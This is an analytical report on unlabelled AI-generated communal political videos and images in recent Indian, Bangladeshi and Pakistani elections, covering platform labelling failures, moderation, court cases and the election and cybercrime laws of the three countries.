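Four investigations checked AI-generated political posts for labels. The newest, The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026), searched by keyword for material about four Indian state elections.

| Source | Period | AI items examined | No AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | 18 to 28 June 2025 | 70 Facebook videos, Bangladesh | 70 (100%) |
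| Toma | June 2025 | 26 TikTok videos, Bangladesh | 9 (35%), possibly more |
| Bellingcat | December 2025 | 42 BJP posts, Assam and West Bengal | 42 (100%) |
| Bellingcat | December 2025 | 41 Congress posts, Assam | 36 (88%) |
| Bellingcat | December 2025 | 15 Trinamool Congress posts, West Bengal | 15 (100%) |
| Abrar and Islam | 1 to 15 January 2026 | 576 Facebook videos, Bangladesh | About 346 (60%) |
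| Abrar and Islam | 1 to 15 January 2026 | 181 YouTube videos, Bangladesh | 171 (94%) |
| Abrar and Islam | 1 to 15 January 2026 | 50 TikTok videos, Bangladesh | 50 (100%) |
| The Quint | January to April 2026 | 19 visuals, four Indian states | 19 (100%) |

The Bangladeshi results are the most damaging for the platforms, because the content was mostly realistic videos of people speaking, which the disclosure rules covered. Bellingcat's results are weaker evidence against Meta, because the samples included still images, for which Meta didn't yet require a label, and posts on X.

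The Quint's 19 items can't be used to calculate a labelling rate, because it presents them as examples of unlabelled content and doesn't say how many labelled items it found. They do show that official accounts failed to label content even when they had little to hide. Some of the 19 were videos about manifestos and welfare schemes from the BJP, Congress and the DMK, a party in Tamil Nadu.

Facebook's improvement from no labels in June 2025 to labels on 40% of videos in January 2026 may not be real, since the two samples came from different pages. The YouTube figure comes from only seven channels and the later TikTok figure from two accounts, so one uploader's habits could change either figure a lot. But carelessness or dishonesty by particular uploaders doesn't fully explain the missing labels, because Abrar and Islam found labelled and unlabelled AI videos on the same page.

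TikTok's apparent decline is also doubtful. In June 2025, 17 of the 26 videos had a notice in the description that read "This information is AI-generated and may return results that are not relevant". Toma thought TikTok's systems had probably added it after detecting AI. But the word "results" makes it sound more like a warning about search suggestions than about the video. If so, none of the 26 had a real label, which would match the January finding.

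The table omits the number of unlabelled AI posts found by DAHRD, the Dutch advocacy group that studied the Assam campaign, because reports of it conflict. BOOM (2026) reports that 64 AI posts on Facebook and 108 on Instagram remained unlabelled. Those 172 posts are 40% of the 432 that DAHRD thought were probably AI-generated, but BOOM also says that most of the 432 had no disclosure. Scroll reports that the platforms applied no labels at all.

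### Why labels go missing

Meta's Oversight Board examined Meta's AI labels after a fake video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa drew more than 700,000 views. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, which the Board published in March 2026, reports that Meta could automatically add its "AI info" label only to still images. Video and audio got the label if the user disclosed the use of AI or if Meta's policy staff intervened, which seldom happened.

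A campaigner who posted an AI-generated voter on Facebook could therefore avoid a label by not disclosing the use of AI. They also had good reason not to disclose it, because an invented endorsement works only if viewers think the person is real. Meta could penalize users who failed to disclose AI, but it told the Board it did so only after repeated failures and a review by its own staff.

Automatic labelling of still images depends on metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. Some AI tools don't add it, and users can easily remove it before posting. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the original's metadata. The Board also cites a study in which only some of the images and videos made with Meta's own AI tools carried proper information about their origin and received the right label.

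Reposting also makes AI videos harder to label. Toma found that party supporters in Bangladesh downloaded and reposted one another's AI videos, especially those that attacked a shared opponent. The person reposting a clip may not know that AI made it, and a label on the first copy may not carry over to the next.

Some viewers don't see a label even when the platform has added one. Abrar and Islam found that the "AI info" notice appeared in the main Facebook app but not on a computer or in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app for basic phones and slow connections. People using those versions would have seen no label on any of the 576 videos. Abrar and Islam also cite an investigation by Mozilla and AI Forensics, which found that TikTok Lite had no AI labels either.

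Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram over 29 days in October 2024. These numbers don't show what share of AI content Meta labelled, because nobody knows how much it missed. Users rarely looked for more detail. Facebook displayed the labels more than 380 billion times, and users tapped or otherwise acted on them about 26 million times, or about once for every 15,000 views. People can learn from a visible label without tapping it, but they won't see a notice inside a menu unless they open the menu.

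The Oversight Board asked Meta to write separate rules for AI content, improve its detection of AI video and audio, and explain its penalties clearly. According to Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Meta declined on 8 May 2026 to write separate rules and said it was still assessing the recommendation on penalties. The penalties it announced in December partly address the Board's requests and give creators their first strong reason to disclose AI use. But Meta can penalise only what it detects. If it relies on metadata, people can avoid penalties by stripping it out. Running an AI detector on everything would flag many genuine recordings, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when AI content is rare.

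### A correct label on a hateful picture

An AI label shows viewers how a picture was made, but not whether its message about Muslims or Hindus is fair. A label can expose a fake recording, but people looking at a cartoon of Muslims as snakes already know it isn't a photograph.

The Assam BJP could have followed the labelling rules by putting "AI-generated" on its video depicting a state overrun by men in skullcaps, without changing the message. The Oversight Board notes that Meta's labels don't reduce a post's reach by themselves, although users who try to share some labelled posts may see a warning. Meta's December penalties won't change this for most AI illustrations, since they exempt content that is obviously unreal.

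Such pictures need no label and make no specific claim for fact-checkers to rate, so moderators would have to remove them under the rules on hate speech. Moderators who do not know the conspiracy theory may not recognise the hatred. Meta, for example, found nothing against its policies in the "rail jihad" images that BOOM sent it.

### Reported posts that stayed online

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate reports that, of 187 posts flagged from its collection of anti-Muslim AI images, X removed one and Facebook and Instagram removed none. The Center classed posts as hateful using the United Nations' definition, and the platforms' rules may be narrower. Even if only a tenth of the posts broke those rules, the platforms should have removed about 19.

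The Haifa case shows one way that complaints can fail. Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's automated systems never gave it enough priority for human review. Another system sent it to fact-checkers, who had too many items to get to it. Meta investigated the page only after the Oversight Board asked about it, and then disabled three accounts behind the page. Nobody has shown that the Center's reports failed in the same way, but a company that relies on similar sorting in India could easily leave up hateful posts that no moderator had approved.

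DAHRD's findings in Assam are similar. According to BOOM, Meta and X took no action on flagged content, and 31 deepfakes of Gogoi and all 68 posts in a three-year series celebrating evictions stayed online without warnings. It isn't clear whether DAHRD had reported all this material to the companies or only flagged it in its own data. If DAHRD hadn't reported it, the platforms failed to find the posts but didn't ignore complaints about them. Some of the eviction posts may also have been within the platforms' rules, since praising a government policy isn't always hate speech.

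DAHRD's one exception was the video of Chief Minister Himanta Biswa Sarma shooting at Muslims, and it thought the account had probably deleted that clip itself. After Bellingcat asked about the party posts it had judged hateful, Meta said it was reviewing them and would "take appropriate action on any violations". X hadn't replied by publication.

Disinformation researcher Bharat Nayak told Bellingcat that controlling new types of content has always been the platforms' responsibility. That is fair for posts a platform hosts openly and recommends to strangers, but harder to apply to private messages.

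### What WhatsApp can and can't do

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the recipients' phones can unscramble them. The company can't search private chats for hate speech, remove a video it hasn't seen or check a picture on its servers for signs of AI. It therefore had no way to spot the false ricin video that Chowdhury investigated unless someone in one of the groups reported it.

Encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading messages, but the company can still limit how they spread. It can restrict how many chats a user forwards a message to at once, and its app already counts forwards to show the "forwarded many times" label. These measures slow down all popular messages, true or false. The company can also ban accounts that send messages in bulk, because it can see an account's activity without reading its messages.

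If a recipient reports a message, their phone can send WhatsApp a readable copy. Reporting works best when hateful material reaches someone who objects to it. In a group whose members all share a prejudice, probably nobody will report anything, and the people targeted aren't there to see the material. Fact-checking tiplines have the same weakness, since a user must doubt a clip and then forward it.

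Meta has more control over its AI assistant, which is built into WhatsApp. Requests to the assistant go to Meta, so the company can refuse to make a hateful picture, or can watermark it before anyone shares it. Such watermarks helped BOOM trace many of the "rail jihad" images, but they don't help if somebody crops them out or uses another company's tool.

In principle, WhatsApp could check pictures for AI metadata on the user's phone and label them without sending them to the company. The check would miss files already stripped of their metadata, and any system that inspects private messages on people's phones could later be used to look for other material, including political content.

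### The case against faster removal

Journalists and digital rights groups fear that pressure to remove posts quickly will suppress satire and dissent. Indian officials already get platforms to remove a lot of material. The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* reports that Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times the number a year earlier. Between March and July 2026, the authorities ordered platforms to take down 298,000 links, more than 82% of them flagged by state governments, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). The government said all the links were connected to cybercrime or other unlawful activity.

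Neither total shows how much of the material was communal, AI-generated or legitimate. People whose posts disappear complain that they can't find out why. Sachin Gupta, who received two takedown notices from X, told The News Minute that freelance journalists and creators have nowhere else to publish.

Indian law now gives platforms three hours to obey a removal order, and Digital Rights Monitor reports that critics warn this could lead to over-blocking. A company that can't examine a post properly in that time, and may be liable for leaving it up, has an incentive to remove it. Newslaundry (2026) cites a report that found no explicit exemption for journalism, art or satire in India's AI rules.

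Satire makes this material hard to moderate. The Quint found an unlabelled AI video of a dance-off between Sarma and an opposition politician, which is harmless mockery. The BJP's "Evil Queen" video also mocked a chief minister, but it presented Muslim food, clothes and vocabulary as a corruption of Bengal. A moderator who doesn't know Bengali and has a few minutes to decide could easily remove both videos or keep both. In August 2026 Indian officials asked Meta to strengthen human moderation and improve its understanding of Indian languages, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt-Meta Talks* (2026). Those changes would help with this problem more than a shorter deadline would.

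The objection is strongest when the party in power benefits from the hateful material. Before Assam voted, the state police flagged 27 accounts and had an agreed procedure for sending removal requests to platforms, according to The Assam Tribune's *Assam polls*. The police answered to a BJP government, and the party's Assam branch was posting some of the worst AI videos. If platforms complied with such requests faster, they could remove the governing party's critics and leave its propaganda online.

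The national government has also asked Meta not to classify posts from prominent verified accounts as deepfakes without human review, according to IANS's *Govt asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026). Human review would help protect genuine statements from being mislabelled by an unreliable detector. It would also slow action against official party accounts and ministers, who posted some of the deepfakes of Gogoi.

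These are good reasons to distrust removal on government orders, but they don't excuse the platforms for leaving up posts that break their own rules. Reducing a post's reach, as Meta now plans to do with undisclosed AI content, is milder than deleting it, but mistakes would still do harm. If Meta wrongly flagged a Muslim family's genuine video of their burning house, few people would see it until the family had won a review, and by then a false account of the fire might have spread.

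## What do the three countries' laws forbid, and are they enforced?

All three countries have laws against stirring up religious hatred, and India and Bangladesh also have rules on AI in election campaigns. Authorities have rarely enforced either against the parties and supporters who made communal AI material. India's Supreme Court took nearly seven months to deal with an application to remove a video in which the Assam BJP depicted the state without the party. It closed the case 20 days after Assam voted, without making any order about the video. But when the BJP complained in November 2026 about a deepfake of its own president, Delhi police opened a case by the next day.

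### India's election law

Section 123 of India's Representation of the People Act, 1951 lists "corrupt practices", for which a court can cancel a winner's election. A candidate may not ask people to vote for or against someone on grounds of religion, and in 2017 the Supreme Court held that this covers the voters' religion as well as the candidates'. Promoting hatred between religious communities to help or harm a candidate is also a corrupt practice. Section 125 makes it a crime to promote such hatred in connection with an election, punishable by up to three years in prison.

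Section 123 is hard to use against a party's social media team. It covers only candidates, their agents and people acting with their consent, and the Act defines a candidate as someone who has been nominated. The Assam BJP posted "Assam without BJP" about seven months before the vote, when no one had yet been nominated. Section 125 applies to anyone, but the police have to open a case.

The Model Code of Conduct covers parties and candidates from the announcement of an election until it ends. It isn't a statute, so the Election Commission relies mostly on warnings. In *Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay versus Union of India* (2026), a Supreme Court of India judgment on hate speech, the Commission's lawyer said that it sends notices to candidates accused of hate speech and considers their replies. It can then issue advice or a censure, ban someone from campaigning for a time, or file a criminal complaint.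 The lawyer argued that existing laws were adequate. But Human Rights Watch found Islamophobic remarks in 110 speeches that Modi gave in 2024 while the Code was in force, so these powers did little to restrain the country's most prominent campaigner.

### India's AI rules

The Commission issued its first detailed instructions on deepfakes on 6 May 2024, 17 days after voting began in the national election. It told parties to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. Because the advisory dealt with deception, it did little about the Karnataka BJP's cartoon of a Muslim chick taking everyone's "funds", which was online at the time but didn't deceive anyone.

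In October 2025, before Bihar's state election, the Commission told parties and candidates to label AI-generated or altered campaign material. The label must cover at least 10% of the picture and use words such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content", as Abrar and Islam report.

The central government then amended the IT Rules, which govern online platforms, effective 20 February 2026. Platforms must label realistic synthetic media, and the largest must also ask users to declare it and must take steps to check those declarations. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. The similar deadline from 2024 applied to parties and ran from when they learned of a deepfake.

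| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 123 | Candidates, their agents and people acting with their consent | Once candidates are nominated | No religious appeals for votes or promotion of religious hatred |
| Section 125 | Anyone | In connection with an election | No promotion of religious hatred |
| Model Code | Parties and candidates | From the announcement of an election until it ends | No appeals to communal feeling |
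| Advisory of May 2024 | Parties | While the Model Code is in force | Remove deepfakes within three hours |
| Labelling rule of October 2025 | Parties and candidates | During campaigns | AI label on at least 10% of the picture |
| IT Rules of February 2026 | Platforms | All year | Label realistic AI media; obey removal orders within three hours |

The two most notorious Assam videos avoided the AI rules because the party posted them before those rules took effect. "Assam without BJP" appeared in September 2025 and the shooting video on 7 February 2026. The new IT Rules took effect on 20 February and the Model Code on 15 March. A party can therefore avoid the Commission's rules by publishing its worst material before the election is announced.

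Better timing would have made only a limited difference, because the IT Rules define synthetic media as content that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event, which leaves out most AI illustrations. The Commission's labelling rule is broader, but a labelled picture can still be hateful.

India also has no single law against cloning someone's face or voice, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026). The article describes a labelled AI video of Satheesan dancing with electricity workers during a power shortage, which drew more than five million views within hours. Satheesan joked about it and then asked how the law should treat such creations. A ban on all unauthorised likenesses would cover both this video and the Assam BJP's deepfakes of Gaurav Gogoi.

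India's general criminal law applies all year and forbids promoting enmity between religious communities. The police could have used it against either Assam video on the day it appeared.

### "Assam without BJP" in the Supreme Court

The journalist Qurban Ali and Anjana Prakash, a former High Court judge, asked the Supreme Court to have the video taken down. They applied within an existing case about speeches at Hindu religious gatherings in 2021. That case belongs to a group in which the Court told police in Delhi, Uttarakhand and Uttar Pradesh in October 2022 to open hate speech cases without waiting for a complaint. In April 2023 the Court extended the order to every state and warned that officers who hesitated would be in contempt of court. The applicants' lawyer said the police should therefore have acted on the video unprompted, LiveLaw reports. The applicants also argued that a governing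 party has a greater duty than a private citizen not to spread such material, according to Bar and Bench.

On 7 October 2025, Justices Vikram Nath and Sandeep Mehta issued notice, asking the other side to respond. Pratidin Time's *Supreme Court issues notice to Assam BJP and X over AI-generated hate* (2025) says the notice went to X and the party's Assam branch, while Bar and Bench names X, the Assam government and the central government. Two days later the post was gone, and if the notice prompted this, it had more effect than anything the Court did later.

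The judges had scheduled the next hearing for 28 October, but the case was missing from the list that day. When the applicants' lawyer pointed this out on 31 October, the judges rescheduled it for 25 November, NewsDrum reports. At the November hearing they declined to supervise individual incidents, asking, "How can this court continue to monitor all such instances all over the country?", according to The Wire. They told the petitioners to try the police and then a high court. The lawyers raised the Assam video again on 20 January 2026, when the judges finished hearing arguments. The judges hinted that they would close most of the cases, according to Eastern Mirror.

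The Supreme Court dismissed all 13 petitions on 29 April. It held that only legislatures can create crimes and that existing law already covers hate speech. It also found that most of the petitioners' concerns came from poor enforcement. Anyone the police turn away can complain to a more senior officer, then ask a magistrate to order an investigation, and finally go to a high court.

The judges were right that courts shouldn't invent crimes, but several petitioners hadn't asked them to. Nizamuddin Pasha, who represented some of them, said the problem was the authorities' reluctance to apply existing law to powerful people. Telling these petitioners to go to the police is a weak response in a state where the police report to the party that posted the video.

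The Supreme Court's judgment did make one of the other routes easier. It overturned a Delhi High Court ruling that a magistrate needed the government's prior approval before ordering police to open a hate speech case, so a state government can no longer block an investigation at this stage by withholding approval.

The court also narrowed its earlier orders. Police who fail to open a case on their own initiative are in contempt only if a petitioner shows that they knew about the offence and didn't act. The judges closed one petition that listed 55 alleged incidents of hate speech, because nothing showed that anyone had reported them to the police. They kept open four other contempt petitions, in which people said they had complained and been ignored.

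SabrangIndia's *The Supreme Court blinks when it comes to Hate Speech* argues that the Court undid years of its own work. The Supreme Court Observer's *2026 Supreme Court mid-year review* more mildly describes "odes to fraternity" without concrete intervention. SabrangIndia's criticism is persuasive about the contempt petitions. The earlier orders were useful because they didn't depend on a victim's willingness to go to the police, and the judgment largely put that burden back on victims.

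Another part of the judgment could protect coded attacks. In January 2020, BJP politicians made election speeches that included a slogan about shooting "traitors". The judges agreed with the Delhi High Court that the speeches showed no offence that police had to investigate, partly because they did not target a specific community. Bar and Bench's *From 'goli maro' speeches to 'corona jihad'* summarises this and six other cases that the Court closed. The Communist politician Brinda Karat asked the judges to reconsider, and they refused, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Dismisses Brinda Karat's Review Plea Against Supreme Court's Clean Chit* (2026).

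If "traitors" names no community, a party can argue that "infiltrators" or "Bangladeshis" doesn't either. This explains Himanta Biswa Sarma's view that the shooting video would have been lawful with just the word "Bangladeshis" added. "Assam without BJP" would be harder to defend this way because it named Muslims.

### Complaints about the shooting video

Three sets of petitioners took the shooting video and Sarma's speeches to the Supreme Court: the Communist Party of India (Marxist), Annie Raja of the Communist Party of India, and four people from Assam. ETV Bharat reports that one petition called the video perhaps the "most blatant and disturbing" example of a pattern of hate speech. The Court declined to hear their petitions. It sent the petitioners to the high court responsible for Assam and asked that court to hear them quickly, according to The Wire.

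The Gauhati High Court issued notice on 26 February 2026 to the state and central governments, the state's police chief and Sarma. The judges saw a "fissiparous", or divisive, tendency in the statements the petitioners cited. They still refused to order Sarma to stop while the case continued, saying there would be "a normal restraint", according to NewsDrum.

Sarma defended the video in an interview two weeks later. The Gauhati High Court had set its next hearing for 21 April, 12 days after Assam voted (Outlook India, *Gauhati High Court Issues Notice To Himanta Biswa Sarma Over ‘hate speech’*). The outcome of that hearing is unclear.

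*'Fissiparous Tendency'* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that the petitioners also said Assam's police had opened no case on their own initiative. In a post reproduced by Alt News, Mahua Moitra, a Trinamool Congress MP, had reminded the Supreme Court of its own order the day after the video appeared. That order still required police in every state to act even without a complaint.

### The deepfake of the BJP's president

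Nitin Nabin, the BJP's national president, gave a speech in Chandigarh on Sunday 22 November 2026. A video then circulated in which he seemed to make controversial remarks about China, Pakistan and an Indian fighter aircraft. The BJP said somebody had used AI to alter footage of the speech. Six party representatives complained on Monday to Delhi police, whose cybercrime unit had opened a case by Tuesday, according to Prokerala's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026). The party wanted a forensic examination, the names of the account holders and the removal of the video.

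The alleged offences are different. The Nabin complaint concerns fabricated remarks about foreign policy and defence, not religion, and investigators can compare the clip with the original speech. The Assam BJP is accused of promoting hatred of a community, so a court would have to interpret the video's meaning and its makers' intentions. In the Nabin case, the police also had a formal complaint from an identifiable victim, and complaints usually get faster results.

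These differences explain some of the gap in speed, but they should have mattered less in Assam, where police were under orders to act without a complaint and already knew which account had posted the videos. The Delhi force also answers to the central government, which the BJP leads. Two cases handled by different forces can't prove bias. The evidence of unequal treatment would be much stronger if police had failed to act on a similar complaint about the Assam BJP's deepfakes of Gogoi, which also put a politician in invented scenes.

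### What the enforcement totals show

Officials said they had addressed about 11,000 posts and links during West Bengal's 2026 campaign. In Assam, DAHRD reported 119 violations that drew no public action.

Both claims can be true. They come from different states, and officials can deal with a post without announcing it, for example by asking a platform to remove it. DAHRD also judged for itself what broke the rules. But the 11,000 figure measures only how active officials were, and doesn't distinguish removing satire from removing communal posts. To show that they enforced the rules fairly, officials would have to publish how many of the posts came from each party, how many were communal and what happened to each.

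### Bangladesh's election code

Bangladesh's code of conduct for parties and candidates in the February 2026 election explicitly restricts AI. Clause 16(b) bans using AI with "dishonest intent" in any election matter. Clause 16(g) bans false, misleading, biased, hateful, obscene or defamatory content, whether or not AI made it, if the aim is to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation. It covers parties, candidates and people acting on a candidate's behalf.

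Ruhul Amin Mollick, the Election Commission's spokesperson, told Abrar and Islam that "dishonest intent" mainly means spreading false information, and that criticism is allowed if it isn't fabricated. It is unclear whether this definition covers the synthetic Hindu voters. The Commission could reasonably treat an invented voter as false information, but a campaigner could reply that the video is a dramatised advertisement. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, said that the law wasn't clear enough and that the Commission should have required labels on AI content. Under such a rule, nobody would need to prove the maker's intent.

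Clause 16(g) bans hateful content only if it is also meant to mislead voters or damage a person's reputation, so a video that vilifies Hindus as a group may fall outside it. The clause also doesn't clearly cover independent supporters. To use it against the pages that posted pro-Jamaat videos, officials would have to show that the pages were acting for the party or a candidate, which Jamaat had denied.

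Bangladesh's chief election commissioner promised legal action against AI disinformation on 12 December 2025. According to Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*, the authorities had taken none by 18 January, less than four weeks before the vote. The interim government's press office referred the newspaper to the technology ministry, which had set up four email addresses and a hotline for complaints. On 14 January the army warned the public about AI videos that misused its image. Four days later, a video of an AI-generated soldier endorsing a party was still online with more than a million views.

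Some of the delay came from uncertainty about whether people could campaign online before official campaigning began on 22 January. Abdul Alim, a former member of the country's electoral reform commission, told Prothom Alo that the law was unclear on this, but he thought the Commission could have acted anyway. Jamaat, whose supporters made many of the videos, also complained that it was the main target of AI attacks and that the Commission had done too little. It is unclear whether the authorities penalised anyone under either clause before the vote.

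### Pakistan's cybercrime law

Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act has made it a crime since 2016 to spread religious or sectarian hatred online. In January 2025 parliament added a broader offence. People can now go to prison for up to three years for spreading information they know, or have reason to believe, is false and likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The amendments also created a special tribunal, an investigation agency and a regulator that can order content removed.

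Pakistan's new offence covers falsehoods however they are made, including voice clones, trimmed speeches and two-line text posts. That breadth suits the country, because the religious smears in its 2024 election didn't require AI. The amendments came a year after that vote, so they haven't been tested in a national election.

The government presented these provisions as a defence against fake news. Journalists' unions and human rights groups objected that officials could use them to punish dissent, and the wording supports this objection. "Unrest" could describe a lawful protest, and "reason to believe" allows a court to convict someone who thought a report was true. The regulator can also act against content that casts aspersions on the armed forces, judges or members of parliament, which has little to do with protecting voters from fakes.

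The law is also unlikely to help the people whom a religious fake would endanger most. It seems to forbid spreading a fabricated blasphemy accusation, but police usually arrest the person accused of blasphemy. Prosecutors used the same cybercrime law against Shagufta Kiran, the Christian woman sentenced to death over a forwarded image.

### Preparations for India's 2027 elections

Seven Indian states are due to vote between February and December 2027, including Uttar Pradesh, Punjab and Manipur. Intelligence agencies are watching those three especially closely, according to The Sentinel's *Deepfake Scare* (2026). One unnamed official said that hostile groups normally release five to ten deepfakes of political leaders a day and would try to raise this to at least 100 to 150 as the elections approached. They would aim to overwhelm fact-checkers so that some fakes went unchallenged, particularly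 in rural areas.

The official gave no evidence for these numbers, and similar warnings before the 2024 election proved exaggerated. But the tools are much better now, so the earlier exaggeration is only a weak reason to dismiss the new forecast.

The officials expect the danger to come from "anti-national elements" in India and abroad who impersonate top politicians. They don't mention the parties' own accounts, although official BJP accounts posted several of the most widely viewed communal AI videos in Assam. The police response to the Nabin video suggests that the authorities can act quickly against the kind of fake these officials describe. For an official party video that vilifies a religious community, the usual remedy is still a complaint to the state police, and the Commission's AI rules won't apply until it announces the election.
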